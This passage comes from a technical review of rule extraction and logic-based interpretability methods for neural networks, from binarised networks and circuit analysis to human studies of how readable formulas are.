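In a binarised network, every unit outputs either −1 or +1, and the weights are usually limited to these values too. Treating a unit as on or off therefore loses no information. DEXiRE, a rule-extraction tool from 2022, used two-valued outputs to simplify layer-by-layer extraction from ordinary networks. It copied a trained network, gave the copy's hidden units two-valued outputs and trained it further. It then found which units were typically on or off for each class, and combined rules about those units with rules about the input features. Its rules were about as faithful as ECLAIRE's in most tests and took less time to extract, but they depend on a retrained copy of the network.

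Chan, Tarraf and colleagues (2026), in *From Constraints to Causality*, translate a binarised network into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens sit in *places* and move when *transitions* fire. A transition can fire only when all the places leading into it hold a token. Each multiplication, sum and sign decision in the network becomes a transition, so a run of the net records the steps that produced the prediction, including their order, which a conjunction does not record.

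Their example has two inputs and two hidden neurons. Neuron 1 computes the sign of −x₁ + x₂, neuron 2 computes the sign of x₁ − x₂, and the output is the sign of the two results after multiplying each by −1. The sign of zero counts as +1. (The paper's formal definition has −1 for zero, but its net and its results use +1.) Changing x₂ from −1 to +1 flips the prediction:

| Step | Input (−1, −1) | Input (−1, +1) |
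|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1: sum | 0 | +2 |
| Neuron 1: sign | +1 | +1 |
| Neuron 1: contribution to output | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2: sum | 0 | −2 |
| Neuron 2: sign | +1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2: contribution to output | −1 | +1 |
| Output: sum | −2 | 0 |
| Output: prediction | −1 | +1 |

The change reaches both neurons, but only neuron 2's output changes. Neuron 1's output stays the same because 0 and +2 have the same sign. A formula over the inputs would describe the two cases as "x₁ = −1 AND x₂ = −1" and "x₁ = −1 AND x₂ = +1", without mentioning either neuron.

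Chan and colleagues argue that neither a constraint solver nor the activation values alone reveal this path. That seems overstated for a feedforward network. Recording every unit's value during two forward passes gives the numbers in the table, and the wiring shows which step depends on which. The two neurons also work in parallel, so the order in which their transitions fire doesn't matter. The net's contribution is a form that existing tools can search, for instance for any run in which a given input reaches the wrong output.

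Chan and colleagues have shown this only on that minimal network, which already needed 66 places and 60 transitions. They checked all four inputs and compared the two runs by hand. They have not proved that the translation is correct in general, and they expect the number of states to search to grow much faster than the net.

### What a readable network costs

Carrow and colleagues follow Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that explanations computed after training can misdescribe a model, whereas a readable model is its own explanation. This is a good argument against approximate explanations, but it does not apply to exact traces, which describe an ordinary ReLU network without error. The advantage of logical units over exact traces is that their formulas can be shorter and use conditions such as "income > 4.99" instead of weighted sums of every feature.

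As with the rules of Shams and colleagues, using the formula in place of the network makes the explanation exact, but anything lost in translating the network into the formula then reduces performance. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) avoids this loss by proving, as part of learning, that its network and formula agree on every input in a declared domain.

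The loss in F1 from using a formula varies a lot by task. On the diabetes survey, the disentangled formula had an F1 of 0.861, against 0.896 for a conventional network and 0.871 for a decision tree. But it had about 28 rules with two conditions each, while the tree had 31,394 branches. Giving up one point of F1 for a much smaller model seems well worth it, although a pruned tree would have been a fairer comparison. Few people would accept the loss on forest cover if the predictions mattered, since the formula reached 0.823 and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.942.

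Carrow and colleagues' readable networks performed almost as well as random forests on 22 tabular data sets. They averaged 98% of a random forest's AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one), while conventional networks averaged 87%. Pammer and colleagues compared their formulas only with other rule and tree learners, so their high accuracies do not show how much accuracy a model loses by being readable.

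These results come mostly from tables whose columns already have names. Carrow and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether their approach works for images or language, and they did not test whether people find the explanations useful.

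## Rules over learned features in image and language models

Photographs consist of pixels and text consists of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), so neither has named columns to write rules about. A rule about one pixel can fail when an object in the picture moves. Researchers therefore look for conditions on features that image and language models have learned.

### Why raw neurons say little

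Large models have too many neurons to be converted exactly into a decision tree. Prophecy's rule for predicting when CLIP answers correctly did no better on new pictures than a rule with no conditions.

Single neurons also tend to mix meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews the usual explanation, *superposition*: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and one neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts. An active neuron may then mean only that one of several unrelated concepts is present.

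Language models add another difficulty. A *transformer*, the standard design, keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Its MLP layers are ordinary feedforward networks that process each token separately, while its other layers contain *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A head scores each available token against the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average. The weights depend on the text through an exponential function, so fixing every neuron's on/off state no longer leaves a linear formula.

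A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's numbers from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write it as:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

Here x is the original list of numbers, z holds the features, σ sets most of them to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. "Feature 12 is on" is again a yes/no condition, ideally one with a single meaning. But x̂ only approximates x, so a formula over these features has some error even if the rules are extracted perfectly.

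### NeuroLogic and the parts of a dog

For image classifiers, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, skip the autoencoder. Their method, NeuroLogic, selects a few neurons per class and names them afterwards. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and find the neurons that at least 95% of a class's images turn on and that are specific to the class. In ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the chosen layer is the output layer, so this is simply the score for the class.
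2. Rank the neurons in the layer before by their average contribution to that score (value times weight), and keep the top 15.
3. Give each of these neurons a threshold t and the condition "value ≥ t". The best t maximises the share of the class's images at or above it plus the share of all other images below it.
4. Record which conditions hold on each training image of the class, and join the distinct patterns with OR.

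Geng and colleagues illustrate the last step with four conditions and five inputs, which produce three patterns:

(P₁ AND P₂ AND P₃ AND P₄) OR
(P₁ AND P₂ AND P₃ AND NOT P₄) OR
(P₁ AND P₂ AND NOT P₃ AND P₄)

This DNF simplifies to the CNF "P₁ AND P₂ AND (P₃ OR P₄)", which is much easier to read. The ResNet50 formulas are far longer, averaging 236 patterns of 15 conditions each, or about 3,500 conditions per class.

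These rules classify 71.27% of images correctly, compared with 76.13% for ResNet50. Geng and colleagues do not report fidelity, the share of images on which the rules and the network agree. If both accuracy figures refer to the same images, fidelity could be anywhere from 47% to 95%, depending on how much the errors of the rules and the network overlap.

To name a condition, the researchers go back to the photographs. Take a picture of an English springer, a breed of spaniel. Each neuron in the last hidden layer averages a 7 × 7 grid of values that correspond to positions in the picture. The researchers enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, cover the region with the highest values and run the network again. If the neuron falls below its threshold, they count the region as the cause. In pictures of springers, the region for neuron 1007 is the nose around the nostrils, and for neuron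 2030 it is both ears. A person compares such regions across several pictures and picks a name, which leads to the rule:

IF nose AND ears AND legs THEN English springer

The rule held for all 892 springer images in the count. A similar rule for garbage trucks, with tires, truck body and truck head, held for 779 of 904. The count does not include other animals that satisfy the springer rule. That rule is wrong if read literally, because nearly every dog has a nose, ears and legs, and ResNet50 distinguishes more than a hundred breeds. The conditions on the neurons are probably narrower, since step 3 chose their thresholds to separate springers from everything else. In that case, the word "nose" leaves out the detail that helps to identify a springer.

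Naming neurons by eye is also unreliable. Geng and colleagues first write that neuron 1196 responds to the surroundings in pictures of garbage trucks, such as the road and nearby buildings, but later write that it responds to the body of the truck.

On an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, the researchers measured how much accuracy the rules lost when named features replaced neurons. The original rules had about 1,640 patterns per digit and classified 89.4% of test images correctly, against 97.6% for the network. An image counted as classified only if it matched the rules of exactly one digit. Many first-layer neurons resembled templates, such as the upper half of a 5. When the researchers replaced the neuron conditions with a count of pixels matching each template, accuracy fell to 83.4%.

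### Rules for attention features

People usually interpret a sparse autoencoder's features by reading the texts that activate them most. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead derive rules from the model's weights in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. A second set of 24,576 features describes the heads' inputs.

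Whether a pair of input features matters depends on two scores. The attention score measures how strongly a feature of the current token makes the head attend to a feature of an earlier token. The value score measures how much that earlier feature then raises the output feature. Considering all 600 million pairs would take too long, so the method keeps the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. It then ranks these 10,000 pairs.

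The pairs lead to three types of rule:

- A *skip-gram rule* turns the feature on when one token appeared earlier and another is the current token.
- An *absence rule* weakens the feature when a distracting token appeared earlier.
- A *counting rule* depends on how often a token has appeared. One first-layer feature, for example, tends to be stronger when "games" occurs several times.

In the text "If that's his attitude, then", one first-layer feature turns on at "then" because "If" came earlier. That single pair explains most of the feature's top examples. Other features need several pairs, which join into a DNF. For a feature related to cars, part of it is:

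("vehicle" earlier AND "cruise" now) OR ("truck" earlier AND "seat" now)

Absence rules are the strongest argument for this approach. Another feature turns on at "com" if the slashes of a web address came earlier. Anyone reading its top examples would conclude that it marks the end of web addresses. But it stays off at the end of Twitter's address, so a better description is:

slashes earlier AND "com" now AND NOT "twitter" earlier

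The token "twitter" has a higher attention score than the slashes (0.097 against 0.079), but its value score is close to zero (−0.007 against 0.119). Since the attention weights must add up to 1, "twitter" takes weight away from the slashes and contributes almost nothing itself.

"NOT" is a simplification here, because the number of times a distracting word appears also matters. When Friedman and colleagues put one to four copies of such a word at the start of a text, the feature's average value fell further with each copy. Most features with a skip-gram rule had at least one distracting word, although only 5% to 25% of the texts that matched the rule contained that word.

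To test the skip-gram rules, the researchers sampled 100 features from every head. For each feature, they mixed the texts that activated it most with an equal number of random texts that did not activate it, then used the rules to predict which texts activated it. They report precision, recall and F1 only as curves. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but features in later layers needed more rules, and those rules still described them less well.

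The test is lenient. Half the texts are positive, so a rule that always predicts "on" has an F1 of 0.67. Random texts also rarely come close to satisfying a rule, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. Dropping the exception for "twitter" from a web-address rule would therefore barely lower its score.

Only first-layer rules translate directly into tokens. A rule in a later layer refers to features that earlier layers computed, and the method has no rules for the MLP layers in between.

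### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Researchers also study how a model's parts combine. A *circuit* is the subset of a model's connections that matters for one task, and researchers usually find it by changing the value of one connection at a time. They can start from a working run, such as GPT-2 completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and replace one connection's value with its value from an altered sentence. They can also start from a run on the altered sentence and restore one connection's original value.

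Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that the two tests find different connections. In their toy model, unit B receives signals from A₁ and A₂. An intact signal is 1 and a corrupted one is 0, except that A₂ sends 1.5 in the ADDER gate.

| Gate | Value of B | Both intact | One corrupted | Both corrupted | One restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
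| AND | ReLU(A₁ + A₂ − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − A₁ − A₂) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(A₁ + A₂) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 |

Corrupting one signal breaks the AND gate but not the OR gate, because the other path still works. Restoring one signal repairs the OR gate but not the AND gate. The ADDER gate responds to both tests. The common practice is to corrupt only working runs, which can lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that neither path of an OR gate matters.

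The corruption and restoration tests correspond to the two kinds of explanation for a single prediction. If the corrupted values represent all alternatives, corrupting one signal at a time finds the contrastive sets with one member, and restoring one at a time finds the sufficient reasons with one member.

Some search methods find only part of an OR gate. A greedy search corrupts A₁ and, because the output doesn't change, leaves it corrupted. A₂ then appears essential because A₁ can no longer substitute for it. If the search had started with A₂, A₁ would have appeared essential instead. Methods that use gradients to estimate each connection's effect, with all the others intact, find neither A₁ nor A₂.

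Chen and colleagues combine the tests, labeling a connection AND if only corruption reveals it, OR if only restoration does, and ADDER if both do. They tried this on GPT-2 small with three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, giving a plausible end year for a war, and choosing the right pronoun, such as "themselves" after "many girls".

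Removing a circuit found with both tests damaged the model's performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by corruption alone, as expected if the combined circuits include the backup paths. Repeated searches with both tests also produced more similar circuits. On the name task, with circuits of 1,000 connections, one method's circuits differed from each other by about 90 fewer connections on average when it used both tests. But the circuits found with both tests were mostly no better at performing the task on their own, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

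The labels depend on how many connections each test can select. If one test selects many more than the other, some ADDER connections get the wrong label, so the researchers kept the numbers roughly equal. But with exactly equal numbers, the method must find as many AND connections as OR connections, whatever the model contains. The reported proportions are therefore weak evidence of how common each gate is.

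In the name task, AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, a head that continues repeated patterns needed input both from heads that detect a repeated token and from heads that look at the previous token. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, which could replace one another. ADDER gates contributed most to the output. Much of what these circuits do is therefore adding up evidence, which a short formula of ANDs and ORs describes poorly.

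### When does a neuron matter for arithmetic?

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) uses the same kind of interference to extract rules from larger language models. Its method, MechaRule, looks for single neurons that change a model's answers when switched off, and learns a formula for the questions on which this happens. Here a "neuron" is one number in an MLP layer's output, and switching it off means replacing it with its average value while the model writes its answer.

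The questions are addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "17 + 25 =", with numbers up to 299. A language model compares correctly and incorrectly answered questions and proposes conditions, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". MechaRule then switches off groups of neurons. It discards a group if switching it off reliably changes fewer than 20% of answers, and otherwise splits the group in two and repeats. For each neuron that remains, it learns an OR of conjunctions that predicts when switching the neuron off changes the answer.

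| Model | Questions answered correctly | Neurons found | Neurons with a good rule | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 48.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 11.7% |

A rule counts as good if its predictions correlate at 0.70 or more with the actual changes on held-out questions. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that became right in at least one test with a neuron switched off. This share is less impressive than it looks because Qwen2-7B had 135 separate chances to get each question right, and nobody knew in advance which neuron to switch off.

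The group search can miss neurons. In one comparison on Qwen2-7B, it used 2% of the tests needed to check every neuron. It found 120 of the 160 neurons that could break correct answers, including all 48 of the strongest, but only 11 of the 168 that could correct wrong ones. A strong neuron that breaks answers is usually still detectable within its group, but switching off its neighbours too can hide the effect of a neuron that corrects answers.

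Most of the neurons found in Qwen2-7B have a readable formula that works on new questions, which is rare for a model of this size. But the formula predicts when an intervention changes the answer, not what the answer is. If a neuron's rule is "the result is between 175 and 200", we know that the model depends on the neuron for results in that range, but we don't know how it adds. Sovrano and colleagues compare their findings with earlier evidence that language models do arithmetic with many partial heuristics instead of one general procedure. A collection of rules like these would be consistent with that evidence.

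### Scoring a formula with Symbolic XAI

Symbolic XAI, the method of Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, applies logic to the parts of one input. It divides the model's score for the input into one term for each set of features:

f(X) = sum of μ(L) over all feature sets L

One way to get the terms is to remove words and see how the score changes. For two words, the joint term is what remains after subtracting their separate effects:

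μ(a, b) = f(a and b) − f(a) − f(b)

Take "not bad", with made-up scores for positive sentiment. Suppose "not" alone scores 0.1, "bad" alone −0.2, and both together 2. The joint term is 2 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 2.1. The relevance of a formula is the sum of the terms for all the sets on which it is true:

| Formula | Sets that count | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| not AND bad | {not, bad} | 2.1 |
| bad AND NOT "not" | {bad} | −0.2 |
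| bad | {bad} and {not, bad} | 1.9 |

A standard heat map would give "bad" a high positive value without showing that this depends entirely on "not". The formulas distinguish "bad" with "not" from "bad" without it.

The number of sets doubles with every word, so in practice Schnake and colleagues computed only the terms for sets of up to four features. A search then looks for the formula whose true/false pattern over the sets correlates best with the terms. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", which the model rates as positive, the best formula was:

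NOT "Strange it is" AND "delightfully"

This formula is false for the sentence it explains, because the sentence contains "Strange it is". It can still have a high relevance, because relevance adds up terms for parts of the sentence, including those without the first three words. For a rule to imply the output, the input must instead satisfy its conditions, and every other input that satisfies them must get the same output. "IF not AND bad THEN positive" would also have to hold for "not just bad but unwatchable", which a relevance of 2.1 does not guarantee.

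*Towards understanding the logical reasoning of AI models*, an account from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the method, contrasts the method with IF-THEN rules that only imitate a network. It describes the formulas as rules that closely match how the model decides. The formulas come from the model's own score, but a high correlation on one sentence doesn't show that a formula applies to other sentences.

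Schnake and colleagues tested one general pattern. In 36 sentences of the form "A but B", the best formula usually excluded words from A (93.5%) and included words from B (83.9%). They then gave the model only the B part of 410 such sentences, and accuracy fell from 84.63% to 84.39%, a difference of one correct answer. This is good evidence that the second half usually suffices, though similar accuracy doesn't prove that the individual predictions stayed the same.

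The method also works on images. In a model that recognises facial expressions, the mouth without the eyes mattered more for "happy", and the eyes without the mouth mattered more for "sad".

### How much of a model the rules cover

None of these studies measures what share of a model's computation the formulas describe. Counting the parts they cover gives only a rough sense of scale, since one neuron can matter more than a thousand others. NeuroLogic uses 15 of the 2,048 neurons that feed each class score in ResNet50, and its rules don't describe how earlier layers compute those neurons' values. The attention rules omit GPT-2 small's MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers). The tests of those rules covered about 5% of each head's features. In Qwen2-1.5B, MechaRule found good arithmetic rules for 12 of 43,008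 candidate neurons.

Better coverage will also require rules for features that don't stand for particular words. Liu and Deng checked whether the tokens that a feature promotes belong together, as "cold", "ice" and "freezer" do. In two Gemma-2 language models, only 24% and 26% of features passed on average. These shares depend on the researchers' cut-offs, and a feature that fails may still have a meaning that no short list of tokens captures. Some features affect which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to, and a rule that only names words would miss this effect.

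## Fidelity against readability

An exact formula for a whole network can be too long to read. RENTT's tree for the Forest Cover Type data has over seven million nodes, even though it contains only the paths that the data use. A shorter formula usually disagrees with the network somewhere. Whether the shorter formula is preferable depends on where it disagrees with the network and on whether people can use it better than the exact one.

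### The trade-off as an objective

For a network f and a set D of inputs, the trade-off is to choose the formula g that minimises:

(share of inputs x in D with g(x) ≠ f(x)) + λ · (number of conditions in g)

The first part is one minus the fidelity, and λ is the penalty for each condition. With λ = 0.01, adding a condition improves the objective only if it raises fidelity by more than one percentage point. With λ = 0, length isn't penalized, so any exact formula is optimal. The objective of Pammer and colleagues has the same form, but it counts errors against the true labels because their formula is itself the model, not a description of another one.

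Finding the best formula can be hard even when it must agree with the network on every input, as Golea proved in 1996 for the smallest DNF. One source of difficulty is that the smallest DNF for a class has no conjunctions exactly when no input gets that class. A program that always found the smallest DNF would therefore also determine whether any input gets the class, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks with binary inputs. Practical methods use heuristics, so a long extracted formula doesn't prove that no short one exists.

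### A rare rule and the patient it covered

Suppose a network labels 150 of 1,000 patients "high risk", and this made-up formula matches it on every patient:

(cholesterol > 240 AND blood pressure > 140) OR (diabetes AND age < 25)

The first conjunction covers 149 of the high-risk patients. The second adds only one, a 22-year-old with diabetes and normal cholesterol. Dropping it halves the formula:

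| Formula | Conditions | Fidelity | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conjunctions | 4 | 100% | 4λ |
| First conjunction only | 2 | 99.9% | 0.001 + 2λ |
| "Nobody is high risk" | 0 | 85% | 0.15 |

Of these three, the two-condition formula scores best for any λ between 0.0005 and 0.0745. The 22-year-old counts for a thousandth of the total in the objective, but the explanation is wrong for that patient. The network predicts high risk, while the formula gives low risk and suggests normal cholesterol as the reason.

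One remedy is to require the formula to agree with the network on the patient whose prediction it explains. "Diabetes AND age < 25" meets that requirement with only two conditions. Like a sufficient reason, it is short because it doesn't have to cover anyone else. But it leaves out the rule behind the other 149 high-risk predictions, so it would not help someone who wants to check the network as a whole.

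### Four kinds of agreement

"Fidelity" can therefore refer to quite different things, and a formula can do well on one and badly on another.

| Agreement | What it compares | The two-condition formula |
|---|---|---|
| On average | Outputs over a data set | 99.9% |
| On the instance explained | The output for one person | Wrong for the 22-year-old, right for the other 999 |
| On unfamiliar inputs | Outputs on data from elsewhere | 60% at a clinic where 40% of patients fit only the dropped rule |
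| About internal reasons | The formula's steps and the network's | Unknown without looking inside |

Even perfect agreement on outputs leaves the internal reasons open. Take two small networks whose inputs a and b are each 0 or 1. The first has one hidden neuron, P = ReLU(a + b − 1), and answers "yes" if P > 0.5. The second has two hidden neurons, Q = ReLU(a) and R = ReLU(1 − b), and answers "yes" if Q − R > 0.5. Both compute "a AND b", so that rule has 100% fidelity to each of them. Switching off one neuron reveals the difference:

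| a | b | Both networks intact | First network, P off | Second network, R off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no |

Two networks can both compute "a AND b" through different mechanisms. In the first, one neuron detects a and b together. In the second, one neuron detects a, and another suppresses a "yes" output when b is 0. If that suppressing neuron is removed, the second network outputs "yes" whenever a is 1. The formula "a AND b" therefore describes the mechanism of only the first network, and testing the outputs of the intact networks can't reveal this difference.

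*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can turn a user's decision tree into a network with the same structure. Each test becomes a pair of neurons, one for "true" and one for "false". The next layer joins the tests on a path with AND, computed as max(0, p + q − 1), and the output layer joins paths to the same label with OR, computed as min(1, sum). At that point, the rules describe the network's steps. When the system instead explains an existing network, it trains a new tree on the network's outputs, and nothing ties the tests in that tree to particular neurons.

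### Length matters more than normal form

The number of conditions in a formula is only a proxy for its readability. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested how well people use formulas in different logical forms. They recruited 25 people at MIT and asked each one 60 questions about computer agents that drove on a highway, sorted emergency patients or played the hand game chopsticks. Each question showed a situation and a formula for when the agent takes a certain action, written in English as an indented list. The participant had to decide whether the agent would take that action. The researchers made some agents behave badly so that participants could not answer from common sense alone.

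The eight forms included DNF, CNF, decision diagrams and more deeply nested formulas. Three of them applied negation to whole groups of conditions, as in "none of the following". Participants answered 92.6% of the questions correctly and took 32.5 seconds on average. The table gives a p-value for each property, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the property had no effect. Booth and colleagues counted values below 0.05 as significant.

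| Property | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF structure | 0.594 | 0.739 | 0.472 |
| CNF structure | 0.836 | 0.695 | 0.424 |
| Negated groups | 0.046 | 0.806 | 0.532 |
| Formula size | 0.946 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Subject (driving, triage, game) | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

So size mattered more than normal form, though size affected time and confidence but not accuracy. With 25 participants, the study could have missed a small advantage for DNF or CNF. The result for negated groups is weak by itself, because 24 tests would produce about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. But 23 of the 25 participants also named "none of" as particularly hard. *Explainable AI foundations to support human-robot teaching and learning* (Booth, 2020) reports that negating a single condition also causes difficulty.

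Form can still matter a great deal because it affects length. Booth and colleagues had planned to test two more forms, but dropped them because the formulas became so long that people in the pilot studies were unwilling to engage with them. The finding that people cope with many forms therefore applies to formulas that stay short after conversion. Participants also said an advantage of DNF was that they could stop reading as soon as one alternative held. With CNF, a reader can stop as soon as one requirement fails, because the whole formula is then false.

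### New concepts take longer than extra lines

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote small sets of rules for choosing food or medicine for an imaginary alien, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. One rule recommends dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. Participants chose a recommendation, checked a given one, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong.

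The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long over an answer. The table shows the estimated effect on response time for correct answers only.

| Change | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more item in each recommendation | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
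| Defining concepts separately instead of writing them out in the rules | +13.0 s | +7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

After correction for the number of tests, both effects of concepts were significant in both versions. According to the p-values in the paper's table, the two effects of length were significant only for medicine, though the paper's text has the two versions the other way round. Repetition was not significant in either version.

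A new concept thus added about as much time as five or six extra lines. This was partly because of the experiments' design. According to the longer report on them, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that did not apply.

More surprisingly, separate definitions slowed people down, perhaps because they had to look each name up. The researchers had expected these definitions to help, since naming a group of conditions once and then using the name makes the rules shorter. Tseitin's transformation and the linked rules of Trieu and Son keep formulas small in the same way. Each named concept appeared only twice in the study's rules, so a name that readers already know or use often might still save time.

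None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response time instead. But people were less accurate, and usually slower, when they had to judge the effect of a change to the input, which is the sort of reasoning a contrastive set requires.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) also found that compact rules are quicker to use. Students understood and applied its especially concise rule sets for credit-card data in less than half the time that rules from two rival methods took.

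### Following a rule and judging what it allows

In these experiments, people applied rules to a given case. A safety reviewer has the harder job of deciding whether the rules are acceptable in every case they allow. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with formulas in signal temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary conditions, such as "reach the flag within 30 steps AND always stay away from red players". The 62 participants saw a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a formula that constrained the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, at least one would lose, or no plan satisfied it.

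Participants answered an average of 45% of their 30 questions correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing evenly among the three answers. They saw some formulas in symbols, some in English and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people tended to prefer English. Complexity, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made no significant difference either, though accuracy fell slightly as complexity rose. Participants tended to answer "valid". When a formula allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right, possibly because they stopped looking after finding one winning plan. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

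Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also in a paper called *STL*, tried to help people by having them work through examples. Before answering, some of the 55 participants had to draw either three winning plans or one losing plan that fitted the formula. Accuracy was 66% in this group, 67% in a group that also received feedback on the plans, and 62% in a control group. The differences were not significant, and guessing would give 50% because there were two possible answers.

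This result differs greatly from the 92.6% in Booth and colleagues' study, though the two studies also differ in their logic, questions and task. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people with training in logic checked formulas against single sequences of events. They did better, but they too had only two answers to choose from. The task itself probably accounts for much of the gap. Evaluating a formula on one input takes a single pass through its conditions, while checking what it allows in general requires searching for a counterexample, which is also hard for computers.

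These results give reason to doubt that a formula is readable just because of its format. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that claimed that temporal logic is interpretable and found that none included a test of the claim with people.

### Removing detail and merging it

An extracted formula can become shorter without any rule disappearing, if each rule gives less detail. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, compared two ways of doing this. One of their examples is a rule for flowers:

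IF spiky leaves AND (habitat is water OR habitat is mud) AND head larger than leaf THEN scented

If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, *removal* drops that condition. *Clustering* merges the two habitats into one value, "water or mud", so an explanation for a flower in water gives the merged value instead of "water".

In the experiment, participants studied two examples each of a kind of flower, mushroom and cactus, with explanations. They then classified six new examples of each without help. The paper reports 99 participants, but its four groups add up to 97.

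| Explanations | Participants | Accuracy compared with full detail | Time compared with full detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 19 | | |
| Clustering | 19 | higher (p = 0.009) | no significant difference |
| Removal | 15 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Both | 44 | higher (p = 0.016) | faster (p = 0.018) |

People were significantly faster only when removal and clustering were combined, although Saribatur and colleagues attribute the gain in speed to removal. With 15 people in the removal group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, only clustering clearly helped understanding, and it reorganises an explanation more than it shortens it.

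Removing conditions also reduces fidelity in a way that the experiment did not measure. The condition "spiky leaves" is irrelevant only as long as every flower has them. The shortened rule is exact on the known flowers, but for an unfamiliar smooth-leaved, large-headed flower that grows in water, it wrongly predicts a scent where the original rule does not.

### When readers can change the rules

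The study by Chen and colleagues measured what people learn from a decision tree that describes a network. Its 43 participants worked on tasks about income, house prices and heart disease. For each task, they learned a guideline rule, then predicted the system's answers for 20 cases, both before and after seeing its tree. One group could only read the tree. A second group wrote and edited its own rules, which became the model. A third could also ask the system to suggest improvements. The table shows how often participants predicted correctly, first without the tree and then with it in view.

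| Task | Read only | Edit | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% → 77.1% | 80.6% → 87.5% | 81.4% → 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.6% → 61.9% | 82.5% → 89.6% | 80.6% → 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% → 74.4% | 89.2% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 93.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that editing improves understanding. That may be true, but the comparison is unfair to the read-only group. People in the editing groups predicted the output of a model shaped by their own rules. The read-only group had to predict the output of a network deliberately trained on data that didn't match the guideline they had just learned. A fairer test would add a fourth group that reads rules edited by someone else.

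Editing also changed the model itself. On data like the original training data, the network in the read-only group was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for models that people edited alone and 69.9% for those edited with suggestions. On data that matched the guideline, the edited models did better, at 71.4% and 75.7% respectively, compared with 49.5% for the read-only network. So the system became easier to predict partly because it did what its users had learned to expect.

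The read-only results for house prices are more relevant to ordinary explanations, and they show that a formula can be faithful and fairly short and still fail to inform its readers. The trees in the study had at most 16 leaves and agreed with their networks on about 97% of cases, so anyone who followed the tree step by step would have predicted nearly every answer. Yet people with the tree in front of them predicted only 61.9% of answers correctly, practically the same as without it.

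One participant in that group objected that parts of the tree made no sense, such as a branch where more bedrooms led to a lower price. If others felt the same, they may have trusted their own expectations over the tree.

The suggestions came from an objective that adds up the model's errors on the data, its disagreement with the user's rules, and the number of edits between the user's tree and the new one. Users set the weights of the last two parts with sliders. Unlike the objective at the start of this section, this one penalises unfamiliar rules instead of long ones. Some participants liked the simpler trees that resulted, but one complained that a suggestion had dropped bedrooms and bathrooms from the house-price rules, and another found the system's treatment of house prices "way too simple".

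### Shorter rules and meaningful conditions

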